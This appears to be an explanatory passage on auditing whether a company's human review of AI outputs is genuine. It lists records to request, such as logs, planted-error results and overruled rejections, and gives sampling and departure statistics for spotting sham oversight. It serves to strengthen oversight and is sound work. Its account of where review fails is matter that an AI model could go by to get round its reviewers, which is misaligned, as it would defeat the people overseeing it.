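An auditor, regulator or customer cannot judge a review programme from its written policies. Useful evidence comes from records that the company would find hard to produce if the reviewers were only there for show:

| Record | What to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Complete log of outputs or actions, matched to the review queue | Items that skipped review, and rejected items that someone resubmitted until they passed |
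| Defect list and answer key | Clear severity levels, who settled the answers, and how many disputed items the company removed |
| Results on planted errors and known sound items | Raw counts of misses and false alarms by severity, and who knew the answers beforehand |
| Back-checks of approved items | Random selection, and checkers with no stake in the result |
| Time allowed and time taken for each item | Limits shorter than the sources take to read, and unpaid overruns |
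| Overruled rejections | Who overruled them, why, and what happened afterwards |
| Warnings before launches | Vague doubts as well as formal objections, including those that proved unfounded |
| Contracts and budgets | Who chooses, pays and renews reviewers, and who can cut the budget |
| Suspensions and departures | Reasons, appeals, and whether strict reviewers leave sooner |
| Responses to poor results | Retraining, searches of past approvals, and tests of whether the changes worked |

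DLA Piper, a law firm, similarly advises companies to record and analyse when people override an AI system, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring and training. Article 26 requires logs to be kept for six months, which may be too short for this. The example team could need 36 weeks to get a reliable score for an individual reviewer, and some defects surface even later.

The outsider should choose which weeks and items to examine, because a company would naturally offer its best. To check whether rejections take effect, the outsider could draw 60 rejected items at random and find out what happened to each. If none went ahead without a recorded reason, the share of all rejected items that did is probably below 5%.

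Departures need closer examination. Suppose six of the example team's ten strictest reviewers lost their work within a year, compared with six of the other 30. Chance alone would put that many departures among the strictest ten only about 3% of the time. The company might have dismissed them for raising too many false alarms. Their results on items known to be sound would show whether they had. If those results were ordinary, the outsider should interview the people who left, without the company present.

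An outsider who can obtain only two of these records should ask for the raw results on planted errors and known sound items, and the list of overruled rejections. If the test results are good but the list has hundreds of unexplained entries, the company's reviewers are capable but cannot reliably block the outputs they reject.
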